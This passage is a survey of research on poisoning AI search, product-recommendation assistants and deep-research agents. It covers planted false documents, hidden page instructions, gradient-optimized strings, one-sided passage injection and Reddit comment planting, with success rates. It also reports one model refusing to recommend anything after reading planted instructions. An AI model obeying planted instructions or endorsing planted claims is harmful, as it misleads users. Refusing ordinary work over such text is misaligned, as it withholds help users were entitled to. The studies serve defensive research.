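Zhu and colleagues tested whether longer research protects an agent from planted false claims. They invented one false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and checked each by hand against authoritative sources to confirm that it was false. DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote supporting documents that varied in style and in the prestige of the supposed publisher. The researchers tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it.

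No report reached the false conclusion when nothing was planted, but an average of 54.7% did when the search could find one planted document. Further documents added little, with the share peaking at 61.0% for three and falling slightly to 58.3% for five. This differs from the steep rise in *PoisonedRAG*, possibly because of the type of falsehood. In the example that Zhu and colleagues print, the planted document describes a feature that a real piece of software does not have. Genuine pages about the software are unlikely to deny a feature that nobody had thought of, so there is probably no contradicting evidence for additional planted documents to outweigh.

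The researchers kept a document only if five models with access to search each judged it misleading. The three models that ran the agents were among those five, yet they wrote reports that endorsed the documents' conclusions. They could detect the falsehood when asked to check a document, but often failed to when writing a report.

Documents styled as scientific papers succeeded in 61.0% of reports, blogs in 53.0%, news articles in 44.0% and social media posts in 37.5%. The success rate was 61.0% with a prestigious publisher and 46.2% with an obscure one. The instructions for writing the documents demanded equal quality at every level of prestige, so this difference should come mostly from the publisher's name and web address. A document's position in the search results barely affected the success rate.

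Timing made the largest difference. False documents led to false conclusions in 40.5% of reports when they entered in the first search, and in 85.5% when they were added to the results of the last search, just before writing. An agent that retrieves a false document early may find better evidence or lose track of the document during later searches, which can't happen when the document arrives in the last one.

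Zhu and colleagues also measured exposure, the share of tasks for which the agent fetched at least one planted document, separately from uptake, the share of those tasks in which the report endorsed the false conclusion. No unexposed report endorsed it, so the overall rate is the product of the two. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker had 72% exposure and 76.4% uptake, for an overall rate of 55%. DeerFlow had 94% exposure and 80.9% uptake, for an overall rate of 76%. DeerFlow did worse mostly because it fetched planted documents more often. With Qwen3.5-397B, both agents fetched them for nearly every task, and the gap came from uptake. The overall rate alone would not show whether a gap came from exposure or uptake, which matters to anyone trying to fix the system.

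Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, behaved similarly in some respects. It endorsed 54% of the false conclusions when given three paper-style documents from prestigious publishers, but only 8% when the publishers were obscure. A single document was less effective here, at 27%. The researchers could not alter the product's web search, so they supplied the documents as the user's own files. Gemini may treat such files differently from pages it finds through search.

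#### Tool results and plain text

Fetched text often reaches a model as a tool result, a message containing the output of a program such as a search tool. A false claim might carry more weight in a tool result than in ordinary text. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested this on Claude Opus 5 in three small studies. In each conversation, the model could choose one of three colour codes for an invented item or abstain. It could not know the code from training, so the studies tested how it treats an unsupported claim when it has no competing knowledge.

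The table shows how often the model gave the false code. Bronder fixed the design of all three studies in advance, but registered a formal pass mark only for the second and third.

| Where the false code appeared | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | | |
| An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | |
| A tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
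| A tool result marked as unchecked | 15 of 24 | | |
| Plain text in the user's message | | | 60 of 60 |

In the first two studies, the user asked for a particular record to be retrieved, and the tool result was then compared with a passing remark by the assistant, which was not a record. This may be why tool results seemed to carry special authority. In the third study, the user announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both. One arrived as a tool result and the other as plain text, and the researcher switched which of them named the item. Plain text was enough every time, contrary to the prediction that the tool result would do better.

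The third study does not prove that the two are equally persuasive, because both were so close to 100% that a difference had little room to appear. It shows that a false claim needs no special presentation if the model treats it as the record it was told to consult. A passage fetched by AI search is in a similar position, because the system presents it as material for the answer.

Marking the record as unchecked did not help. False codes went from 14 to 15 with the label, and on trials where the record was correct, the model gave the right code in only 3 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 12 without the label. These numbers are small, and the labelled version also had a different layout. The rate for plain tool results fell by half between two runs four days apart, and Bronder could not identify why, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

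In a separate run, the model had a reliable tool for checking the code. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false answer. Bronder also changed other parts of the task in that run, so it does not isolate the tool's effect, but the contrast with the other results is large.

#### Claims that the model can check

Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment on planted code comments that supports the idea that checking matters. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short pieces of code, each with one known security flaw. Eight models reviewed the code without comments and then with comments claiming that it had already been audited and that other safeguards covered the risk.

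Detection rates moved by at most five percentage points in either direction. Thornton used McNemar's test to check whether new misses outnumbered new detections by more than chance would explain, ignoring code that got the same verdict both times. No model showed a significant effect. With the comments, the eight models together missed 48 flaws they had detected without the comments, and detected 53 they had missed. More elaborate comments, such as invented audit records with named reviewers, were no more effective on the 30 pieces of code where Thornton tried them.

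Thornton suggests that a comment has to outweigh what the model can see in the code itself. But when a model writes new code, comments help determine what it writes, and Thornton cites an attack of that kind that succeeded about 76% of the time. He draws a similar contrast with Keuper's experiments on paper reviews, where the verdict is a matter of judgement and planted text changed it easily.

The null result has limits. Thornton calculates that even five extra misses in 100, with no new detections, would have fallen just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The printed example of a comment also includes an instruction not to report the flaw, so the experiment did not test planted claims alone. Most importantly, Thornton did not revise the comments after seeing the models' replies, and *ALIBI* (2026) found that comments tailored to a particular reviewing system do consistently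 suppress correct reports of flaws.

The ability to check a claim helps only if the system uses it. Thornton's reviewers had to examine the code as their task, and Claude Opus 5 used a checking tool whenever it had one. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested also had a search tool, but in more than half of their reports they endorsed a conclusion that the same models had recognised as false when asked to verify it.

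### Passages that are true but take one side

Planted passages can also be one-sided without being false. On a disputed question, five accurate passages by supporters of a policy give a different impression from five by its opponents, and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in either set.

*Topic-FlipRAG*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, demonstrated an attack that edits documents already in the store. Wu and Saxena describe two stages. The attacker first uses a language model to find the points in a document that reveal its stance, and shifts them by replacing words, rewriting sentences and inserting phrases. The attacker then adds text that makes the document more likely to be retrieved for many different questions on the topic. The edits introduce no obvious falsehoods. A user study found that the resulting answers moved readers' opinions.

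Wu and Saxena designed an attack, Epistemic Bias Injection, that requires neither access to existing documents nor knowledge of the subject. The attacker has a model write eight passages with varied views on the question, then picks the most extreme without reading any of them by using Wu and Saxena's numerical measure of stance, the polarization score. The attacker then has the model write more passages that take the same side with different evidence and wording.

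#### Deriving the polarization score

The score starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, as in SBERT. *J* anchor passages address the same question but differ in stance, and **e**ⱼ is the embedding of passage *j*. If the topic is constant and the stance varies, the embeddings should vary most along a direction that runs from one side of the dispute to the other.

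Principal component analysis finds this direction. Let **ē** be the average of the anchors' embeddings, and let **C** be their covariance matrix:

**C** = (1/(*J* − 1)) Σ (**e***ⱼ* − **ē**)(**e***ⱼ* − **ē**)ᵀ, summed over all the anchors.

For any direction **u** of length 1, the anchors' positions along **u** have variance **u**ᵀ**Cu**. When this variance is maximised with the length fixed at 1, the derivative of **u**ᵀ**Cu** − λ(**u**ᵀ**u** − 1) is zero. This gives **Cu** = λ**u**, so **u** must be an eigenvector of **C**, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The variance along it is **u**ᵀ**Cu** = λ, so the best choice is the eigenvector with the largest λ, known as the first principal component.

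The polarization score of any passage *d*, with embedding **e**(*d*), is its position along that direction:

PS(*d*) = **u**ᵀ**e**(*d*).

If **u** solves the problem, so does −**u**, so the mathematics does not determine which end means support, and somebody has to read a passage or two to find out. The formula measures position from the origin of the embedding space, not from a neutral passage, so a score of zero has no special meaning and only differences between scores are informative.

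Two texts with nearly identical embeddings get nearly identical scores, because the difference between their scores can't exceed the distance between their embeddings. But two passages with the same score can differ in every other respect, including which facts they leave out.

The derivation does not guarantee that the anchors differ mainly in stance. If half were chatty and half formal, the first component might measure tone instead. Wu and Saxena therefore compared the scores with ratings on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. For 350 passages on 50 questions, the average Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings have the same order, was 0.91.

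However, the ratings came from GPT-5.2 rather than people. Wu and Saxena rely on *Topic-FlipRAG*'s earlier comparison of a model's ratings with human ones. The 0.91 shows that the score ranks passages much as GPT-5.2 does, which is useful but weaker than agreement with human readers.

#### From the passages to the answer

Wu and Saxena define retrieval bias as the average score of the passages fetched in the poisoned run minus the average in the clean run. They define response bias as the score of the poisoned run's answer minus the score of the clean run's answer. Response bias is a stance shift, the distance an answer moves toward one side.

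To see how planting changes the first average, suppose a system fetches five passages with scores of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0. If two planted passages, each scoring 0.8, replace the two lowest, the scores become 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and the average rises to 0.38.

Of this shift, 0.32 comes from the passages that arrived (1.6 divided by 5) and 0.06 from those they replaced (0.3 divided by 5). A retriever drops the least relevant passages, not those with the lowest scores, so the shift may be smaller. If the passages at 0.1 and 0.2 had dropped out instead, the average would have been 0.26. An average can also hide a change completely. Replacing the passages at −0.1 and 0.1 with one at −0.8 and one at 0.8 leaves the average at 0, although the debate in the retrieved passages is now much angrier.

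Wu and Saxena scored both the passages and the answers, because the average score of the passages doesn't determine the answer's score. For each of 452 disputed questions, they planted one, five or ten passages in a store of 4,662 Wikipedia pages and had the retriever return five passages. The prompt told the models to think critically about what they read.

The answers of all three models (Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1) moved toward the planted side by similar amounts, and moved further as the number of planted passages grew. Questions with larger shifts in the passages also tended to have larger shifts in the answers. The result held whether the planted passages came from the high or the low end of the scale. Wu and Saxena's filter, BiasDef, uses the same score to look for planted passages.

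Much of this effect occurs because planted passages displace genuine ones. Depending on their number, the planted passages displaced between 15% and 98% of the relevant genuine passages that the retriever would otherwise have returned. At the upper end, the model read almost nothing but the planter's side. An answer that follows those passages is a fair summary of what the model received, and even a more sceptical model could have supplied the missing arguments only from its own training.

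The size of the shift is also harder to interpret because the attacker used the score to choose the passages and the researchers used the same score to measure the result. If the score partly reflects tone or vocabulary, planted passages would raise the answer's score by passing these on, even if the answer's position had hardly changed. Independent human ratings of the answers would settle how much the position changed.

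There is also some doubt about whether the passages were true. Wu and Saxena ran each sentence through an automatic fact-checker that compares claims with Wikipedia. It gave no verdict on nearly 70% of them. Of the rest, it rated 73% as supported in the planted passages from one side and 79% in those from the other, compared with 63% in the genuine passages. These results are good evidence that this kind of fact-checking would not catch the planted passages. They are weaker evidence that the passages contained no falsehoods, because the checker evidently makes many mistakes.

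### Whether a disputed question has a neutral answer

Whether a government should tighten its limits on carbon emissions depends partly on values, so readers may disagree about whether a summary of the debate is balanced or propaganda. When people don't agree on what an unbiased answer would be, it may seem wrong to say that planted text biases the answer.

Wu and Saxena reply that their definition doesn't need a neutral answer because it only compares the poisoned run with the clean run. They see the threat as an outsider secretly changing which views the system presents. Their definition works for measuring influence because an experimenter can show how far ten passages moved an answer without deciding what the answer should have been.

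A bias recorded under Wu and Saxena's definition does not establish that the answer got worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a store contains mostly critics of a policy and its passages have an average polarization score of −0.5. A campaigner adds accurate passages by supporters, and the average rises to −0.1. The definition records a bias of 0.4, although the answer may now cover the debate better. Wu and Saxena accept that the direction of the shift makes no difference to their definition. They reasonably object to the secrecy, but a polarization score cannot detect it.

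The narrower test for contamination, whether the planted text led to an answer that the evidence supports less well, works better for some of these questions. In one of Wu and Saxena's examples, the question is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The clean answer cites clinical trials and monitoring of millions of doses, while the skewed one focuses on some experts' concerns about fatigue and possible long-term effects. Trials and monitoring are evidence about safety, so an answer that leaves them out is worse, even though people may disagree about vaccination policy. The carbon question also has factual parts, such as the likely effect on jobs. For the part that depends on values, an evaluator can at least check whether the answer still reports the main positions, without deciding which is right.

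True but one-sided text works better on open questions than on narrow ones. On two collections of narrower questions, between 20% and 37% of the generated passages were relevant but lacked the intended slant. Wu and Saxena explain that when the answer to a question is nearly fixed, an accurate passage can't differ much from it. Someone who plants text to change the answer to a settled factual question usually has to say something false, which others can then disprove.

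## Experiments on product recommendations, source selection and research reports

There is no provably correct answer to which coffee machine a person should buy, so a seller can change an assistant's advice without making any claim that others could disprove. Researchers who wanted to help website owners ran the first experiments on this, and security researchers began studying it a few months later.

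### Generative engine optimization as first defined

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced generative engine optimization (GEO). They worried that AI search would take readers away from small publishers by answering questions directly. Search engine optimization (SEO) tries to move a page up a list of links, but an AI answer has no such list and may cite one page for half its text and another for a single clause.

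The researchers therefore measured a page's visibility by how much of the answer cites it and how early. For a source *c*, the measure is

V(*c*) = Σ |*s*| e^(−pos(*s*)/*n*) ÷ Σ |*s*|.

The first sum covers the sentences that cite *c*, and the second covers all *n* sentences in the answer. |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*, and pos(*s*) is the sentence's place in the answer. Sources cited in the same sentence share its words equally. The researchers then rescaled the scores to add up to 1 across all the sources in an answer.

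Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words, each citing a different source. By word count alone, each source gets 25%. The weights for the four positions are 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37, so after rescaling the first source gets 35% and the last gets 17%. A second measure, subjective impression, used GPT-3.5 to rate seven aspects of each citation, such as its relevance and how likely a user was to click on it.

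The main test used 1,000 questions, each with the text of its top five Google results. The researchers picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the question from the five pages. An unmodified page had an average visibility of 19.3%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

| Change to the page | Visibility | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
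| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Use an authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Repeat keywords from the question | 17.7% | −8% |

Repeating keywords, an old SEO trick, lowered visibility. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, adding quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%. These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but later researchers still use the tactics as a baseline.

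Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When they added citations to every page, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. They present this as help for small publishers, but it also means the answers relied more on pages that Google had ranked lower. Visibility is measured by word counts and positions, so it doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

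In one published example of the tactic of adding statistics, the rewriting model added an unsourced claim that the use of robots had risen by 70% over a decade, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt for this tactic allows hypothetical data. A website owner who used the prompt as written could publish invented numbers.

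### Text that raises a product's rank

In 2024, three groups of researchers tested how much a seller could influence a model's recommendations with text written for the model rather than for customers. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199. The researchers then added a string of characters to its catalogue entry and adjusted it until the model put the machine first.

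If *x*(*a*) is the model's whole input with the string *a* inserted, the aim is to minimise

L(*a*) = −log p("1. ColdBrew Master" | *x*(*a*)),

which is the same as making that opening of the answer as probable as possible. The method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a row of asterisks. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to find replacements that should lower L and swaps one in. After 100 steps the ColdBrew Master was the top recommendation, and in a printed answer the model called it relatively inexpensive.

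The effect depended on the order of the products in the catalogue. When the researchers shuffled them, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 runs. For a second machine, a string made in the same way lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the products during the optimization fixed most of this.

The finished string is gibberish, not an instruction or a claim, and a person would notice it on a product page. The seller needs access to the model's internal parameters, which companies do not release for most commercial models. The experiment also assumed that the system had already retrieved the product's entry.

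Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, used readable instructions and real manufacturers' pages covering eight products in each of 50 categories. A product scored 8 if the answer mentioned it first, 7 if second, and so on, with 0 for no mention. In each category, they tried to promote the product with the lowest average score. An attacking model wrote an instruction to put on that product's page, received the resulting score, and revised the instruction over several rounds.

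| Answering model | Average gain in score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

To test Perplexity's model, the researchers hosted altered copies of the pages on a web server and gave the model the URLs. They reused the instructions developed against GPT-4 Turbo, which partly explains the lower gain.

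To find out what determines rankings when no text has been planted, they also rewrote each page to describe a competing brand. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended heavily on the brand name and hardly at all on what the page said about the product. Yet the model still followed an instruction planted on the page, which moved its lowest-ranked products up by five places on average.

#### Fictitious cameras on Bing

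Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested the commercial services Bing Copilot and Perplexity through their ordinary search. They put 50 pages about fictitious products on their own website and asked both services to search it for a recommendation. With a hidden instruction on one fictitious camera's page, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as a comparable one. Bing had always recommended both cameras before the attack, so the ratio came from Bing recommending the competitor less often.

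In another test, Bing chose between fictitious cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the fictitious camera 34.0% of the time without a planted instruction and 59.4% with one, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras. The test questions named the researchers' website, which real users would not do, so Bing was much more likely to encounter the planted text than it would be in practice. The researchers therefore also added a note to their lab's GitHub page, which already ranked well in search results, saying that the page was the only reliable source about the lab. Bing and Perplexity repeated this claim in answers to general questions, and often did not cite the lab's main website, even though it was the top search result.

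The planted text can also be on a different page from the one it promotes. An instruction on one page made Bing cite a fictitious newspaper, the Nachmittag Post, and ignore other news sites. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with at least 95% for instructions on the promoted page itself. But in 80% of the successful cases, Bing did not mention the page with the instruction, so a user would have had no reason to open it.

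Explicit instructions worked best in search, although greeting the assistant by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. When models chose among plugins (add-on tools with written descriptions), wildly exaggerated claims worked but ordinary praise did not.

#### When every seller does it

Nestaas and colleagues also varied how many of four competing sellers planted instructions. A seller got more recommendations by planting them, whatever the others did. But as more sellers did so, all of them ended up with fewer recommendations than if nobody had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything after reading several planted instructions.

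Aggarwal and colleagues could not have found such a loss in their own test of universal rewriting, because their scores always add up to 1 and any loss for one page appears as a gain for others.

### A rewriter trained to win a place in AI overviews

An AI overview is the summary that some search engines show above their results. The simplest systems write it from each result's title, web address and snippet, the short extract shown below the link. In *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, Smirnov (2026) trained Google's small Gemma 3 1B model to rewrite snippets so that an overview would cite them.

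The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and learns from those that earn a reward. The rewriter received a shopping query and a snippet to rewrite. A second model, usually GPT-4.1 nano, then picked the three most relevant of 7 to 10 search results, and the rewriter earned a reward if its snippet was among them. It also earned a smaller reward for keeping the original length, because without that reward it simply learned to write longer snippets.

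The first version received only the snippet it had to rewrite, and its results did not improve. Smirnov then gave a new version the competing snippets as well, and it learned to get its snippet chosen more often. Smirnov concludes that models compare sources with each other rather than judging each one against a fixed standard. That is plausible, since the model choosing among the snippets had to pick three. However, Smirnov dropped an earlier training stage and added a system instruction at the same time, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of adding the competing snippets.

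The printed examples suggest that the rewritten snippets also succeeded because they borrowed details from competitors. One search result linked to a Walmart page about Starbucks gift cards, and the model had not picked it in any of seven runs before the rewrite. The rewritten snippet described four $10 cards, redeemable at most locations, with no value until activated. Those details came from competitors' snippets, and the training didn't check whether they were true of the Walmart page. Training that rewards a tool only for getting text chosen can therefore turn honest text into a false claim without anyone intending it.

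Smirnov tested this danger with three small attacks, one of which worked. That attack planted an absurd and harmful use for watch straps in a competitor's snippet. The planted use appeared in the rewritten snippet, and the overview cited that result.

The method also worked when GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5 nano made the choice, but not with GPT-5 mini. That model relied more on web addresses, which the rewriter could not change. Choosing three results is simpler than writing a real overview. Site owners also don't fully control their snippets, because the search engine extracts them from the page.

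Smirnov's evidence that the models are biased is weaker than the evidence that they can be influenced. Smirnov ran each of 90 queries seven times, changing something each time, such as the order of the results or the prompt. If the model picked three of the seven results at random in each run, some result would be chosen all seven times in about 2% of queries (7 × (3/7)⁷). This happened in 48 of the 90 queries, but a model that reliably picked the three best results would produce the same pattern. In the gift-card example, the model chose Starbucks' own page in only two of seven runs, but that page's snippet was mostly text about carousel slides.

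### How the methods perform on products from late 2026

Kong and colleagues compared five rewriting methods in November 2026, using the web interfaces of ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok in Expert mode. They published pages for 80 fictional brands, each with six versions of the same product. The versions had identical specifications and differed only in their description, customer reviews and price, which varied by at most 0.2%. One version kept the original text, and each method rewrote one of the others.

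The version rewritten by a method called CORE came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. If the text made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. CORE adds text to a page and revises it based on the gap between the page's actual and target rankings. The last rounds of revision used ChatGPT's own rankings, which may explain some of CORE's advantage there.

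Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, without web access, gave the opposite result. It ranked CORE's version last on average and ranked the original text first most often, for 45% of brands. A seller who optimizes for one assistant may therefore rank lower on another. The three services that read the web pages also agreed on the best product for only 49% to 66% of brands.

The order of the links also mattered. When prices were equal, CORE's version came first on ChatGPT for 74% of brands with its link last and 94% with its link first. On Gemini, it came first for 24% with its link last and 29% with its link first, but for 82.5% when the order was random. It is hard to see why a random order would do so much better than either fixed order, so something else may have changed between the runs.

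Kong and colleagues supplied the addresses of the pages, so they did not test whether a rewritten page would appear in search results. Most GEO researchers also keep the retrieved documents fixed, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). Kong and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, SAGEO Arena, in which pages could lose their gains at the search stage.

### Where optimization ends and manipulation begins

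The researchers disagree about when promotion becomes an attack. Aggarwal and colleagues call their own methods "non-adversarial" and contrast them with the adversarial text of Kumar and Lakkaraju. Kumar and Lakkaraju describe a shop promoting its own product as fairly benign compared with attacks that steal data or cause physical harm.

Search companies judge attempts to influence AI answers by technique and purpose. Google defines spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and also bans hidden text and keyword stuffing. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google made the rule on AI responses explicit on 15 May 2026 and presented it as a clarification of existing rules. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* reports that Microsoft's Bing had already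 banned instructions to language models on web pages, with removal from search results as a possible penalty. In its rewritten rules of February 2026, Bing recognises GEO as a practice, but Search Engine Journal reports that a section on "artificially engineered language" now covers content designed to trigger citations.

That last rule is hard to apply, since the purpose of GEO is to get cited. Nestaas and colleagues found that models favour text that closely matches the user's question, so a shop that claims to have the best and cheapest phones does well when people ask for that. Traditional SEO encourages such matching. To ban it only when it misleads, a search company would have to determine whether the claim is true.

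We can judge many of these cases by the test suggested earlier, which is whether the evidence supports the new answer less well than the old one. A clearer page with the same facts passes. Recommending an expensive coffee machine to someone who wants an affordable one fails, even if the seller's motives are benign, and so does a page with invented statistics. Kong and colleagues used an automatic checker to compare the numbers in 400 rewritten descriptions with the product specifications. It flagged 86 descriptions, including all 80 produced by adding statistics. One contained an unsupported claim of an 18% improvement in heat retention.

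The checker skipped the customer reviews, although all five methods had rewritten them too. This harmed nobody because the customers were fictional, but a real shop that rewrote its customers' reviews so that an assistant would recommend its products would be fabricating evidence, even if every number stayed correct.

### Editable pages that deep-research agents keep finding

A marketer who rewrites their own website still has to get it into the search results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies how an attacker can avoid this problem by planting text on a page that agents already retrieve and that anyone can add to, such as a Reddit thread.

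The Cornell Tech researchers wrote 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and how to cancel an internet contract. Each topic had 11 to 33 questions, mostly different phrasings of the same request. They ran the questions through three open-source deep-research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which all searched Google through the same service and wrote their reports with GPT-4o mini.

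User-generated content (UGC) made up between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. The researchers measured how often a page *u* came back with its recurrence, the share of a topic's questions for which agent *A* retrieved it:

ρ(*u*) = (number of questions for which *A* retrieved *u*) ÷ (number of questions in the topic).

In at least 10 of the 11 topics, every agent retrieved the same page of user-generated content (UGC) for two or more questions. OmniThink found the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about two vacuum cleaners, which gives that page a recurrence of 1. Running many searches does not protect an agent if they return the same editable pages, and an attacker can plant text on one of those pages without having to guess the exact question.

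#### How the replayed searches worked

For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the page of user-generated content that had turned up most often in the clean runs. GPT-4o mini wrote a recommendation for an invented restaurant, app or service, then shortened it to about 13 words. When the agent's search returned the chosen page, the researchers' software, GeoStorm, added the shortened recommendation to the end of the snippet before passing it to the agent. Snippets averaged about 25 words and were often all the agents received from Reddit, which blocks simple automated downloads.

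This method did not change the live web. It also kept part of the difficulty of a real attack, because the planted text had no effect unless the agent's own search found the page.

#### Exposure, citation and mention

Zhang and colleagues recorded three events in each run:

- **Exposure** (*E*): the search returns the chosen page, and the agent receives the altered text.
- **Citation** (*C*): the report cites the altered page.
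- **Mention** (*M*): the report contains the name of the invented product or service.

A report can cite the page without naming the product, so citation and mention need separate counts. Mention given exposure, written Pr(*M* | *E*), is the uptake. No report contained an invented name without exposure, so the overall rate is again the product of the two, as in the tests by Zhu and colleagues:

Pr(*M*) = Pr(*E*) × Pr(*M* | *E*).

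For Co-STORM, the exposure was 0.606 and the uptake 0.506. Multiplying these gives an overall rate of 0.307, so about three in ten reports mentioned something that does not exist.

| One altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, given exposure | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Mention, given exposure (uptake) | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
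| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted text. Their results table shows that these figures are the uptake, which is a percentage of exposed runs only.

#### Why the agents differ

Co-STORM puts every snippet it retrieves into its store of notes, which explains its 100% citation rate. STORM researches a question from several perspectives, some of which leave out the planted text. OmniThink splits the retrieved text into pieces and keeps only the three most similar in meaning to the section it is writing, so the planted words sometimes don't reach the model that writes the report.

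Zhang and colleagues call exposure, meaning whether the system receives the planted text, the bottleneck. This fits the results for Co-STORM's citations, but not those for STORM's mentions of the product. STORM did not receive the planted text in 24% of runs, and in another 39% it received the text but did not mention the product.

Altering more pages helped the attacker up to a point. With three pages altered, exposure rose for all three agents, and the overall mention rate reached 41% for Co-STORM, 46% for STORM and 33% for OmniThink. The researchers then altered every retrieved page from a subreddit (a Reddit topic community) or an equivalent section of another site. OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but its uptake fell to 23.1%, so its overall mention rate was 20.0%, slightly lower than with a single page.

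#### Why topics differ

A single altered page got no exposure for questions about weight-loss supplements and almost none for questions about building muscle, because few pages of user-generated content recurred in the search results. By contrast, questions about cancelling contracts or choosing a dating app repeatedly brought up the same discussions.

Uptake also varied by topic. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 100% of STORM's exposed reports and 67% of Co-STORM's. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in none of STORM's and 30% of Co-STORM's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was less likely to treat an unknown currency as credible. When the question was which of two vacuum cleaners is better, uptake was only 14% for STORM and 18% for Co-STORM, perhaps because the question leaves little room for a third product. Many of these percentages rest on about ten exposed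 runs, so small differences between topics are unreliable.

Planted text can be too short to work. On questions about cancelling one company's internet service, Co-STORM's uptake was 15% with eight planted words, 72% with 13, and 100% with 21. OmniThink's uptake stayed between 25% and 50% at every length, which would be expected if the selection of pieces limited it.

#### Full pages instead of snippets

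Some agents read whole pages, where a planted comment is surrounded by much more text. The researchers simulated this by fetching complete Reddit threads from an archive and adding about 130 words to the end. They altered three pages per topic. The median thread was about 1,000 words long, and the planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved.

| Three altered pages | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
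|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake, snippets | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| Uptake, full threads | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Mention in all runs, snippets | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Mention in all runs, full threads | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the full threads with the snippet test on a single page, which makes the loss look small. When both tests used three pages, uptake fell by 9 to 12 percentage points, even though the planted text was ten times as long. Co-STORM's overall rate fell by more than half, mostly because its exposure dropped from 66.1% to 35.7%. Still, an invented name appeared in 19% and 31% of the reports from two of the agents, even though the planted text made up 2% or less of what they read.

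#### A supplement that does not exist

After the researchers released a draft, moderators of a Reddit community about supplements reported that people were already trying such attacks. In response, the researchers tested 460 questions adapted from posts in similar communities. The questions were about compounds with little good evidence behind them, and some asked whether a compound was safe or whether to start taking it. The planted snippet praised a non-existent compound as a better alternative to the one in the question.

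Co-STORM received the planted text in 99 runs (21.5% exposure). The invented compound appeared in 46 of those reports (46.5% uptake), or 10% of all reports. Uptake was almost the same as in the main test, but the overall rate was lower because the questions were more varied and led less often to the same pages. The researchers counted appearances of the name, so some of the 46 reports may not have recommended the compound. The example report they print includes the claim that some users had switched to it for better energy and recovery.

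#### Limits of the experiment

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports and the planted text. Newer models might be more sceptical of a single comment, and the differences between assistants in Kong and colleagues' tests show that one model's preferences are a poor guide to another's. The planted text was fluent, so it was not detected by filters that look for garbled text of the kind Kumar and Lakkaraju used.

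The exposure figures are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. The researchers chose the pages from the agents' own search records for the same questions, whereas an outsider would have to infer them from public searches. GeoStorm also always put the planted words into the snippet. A real search engine might show a different part of the thread or take weeks to index a new comment, and a moderator might delete the comment first. The test was harder than reality in one respect, because it left the comment at the end of the thread, while a real attacker could try to get it voted to the top.

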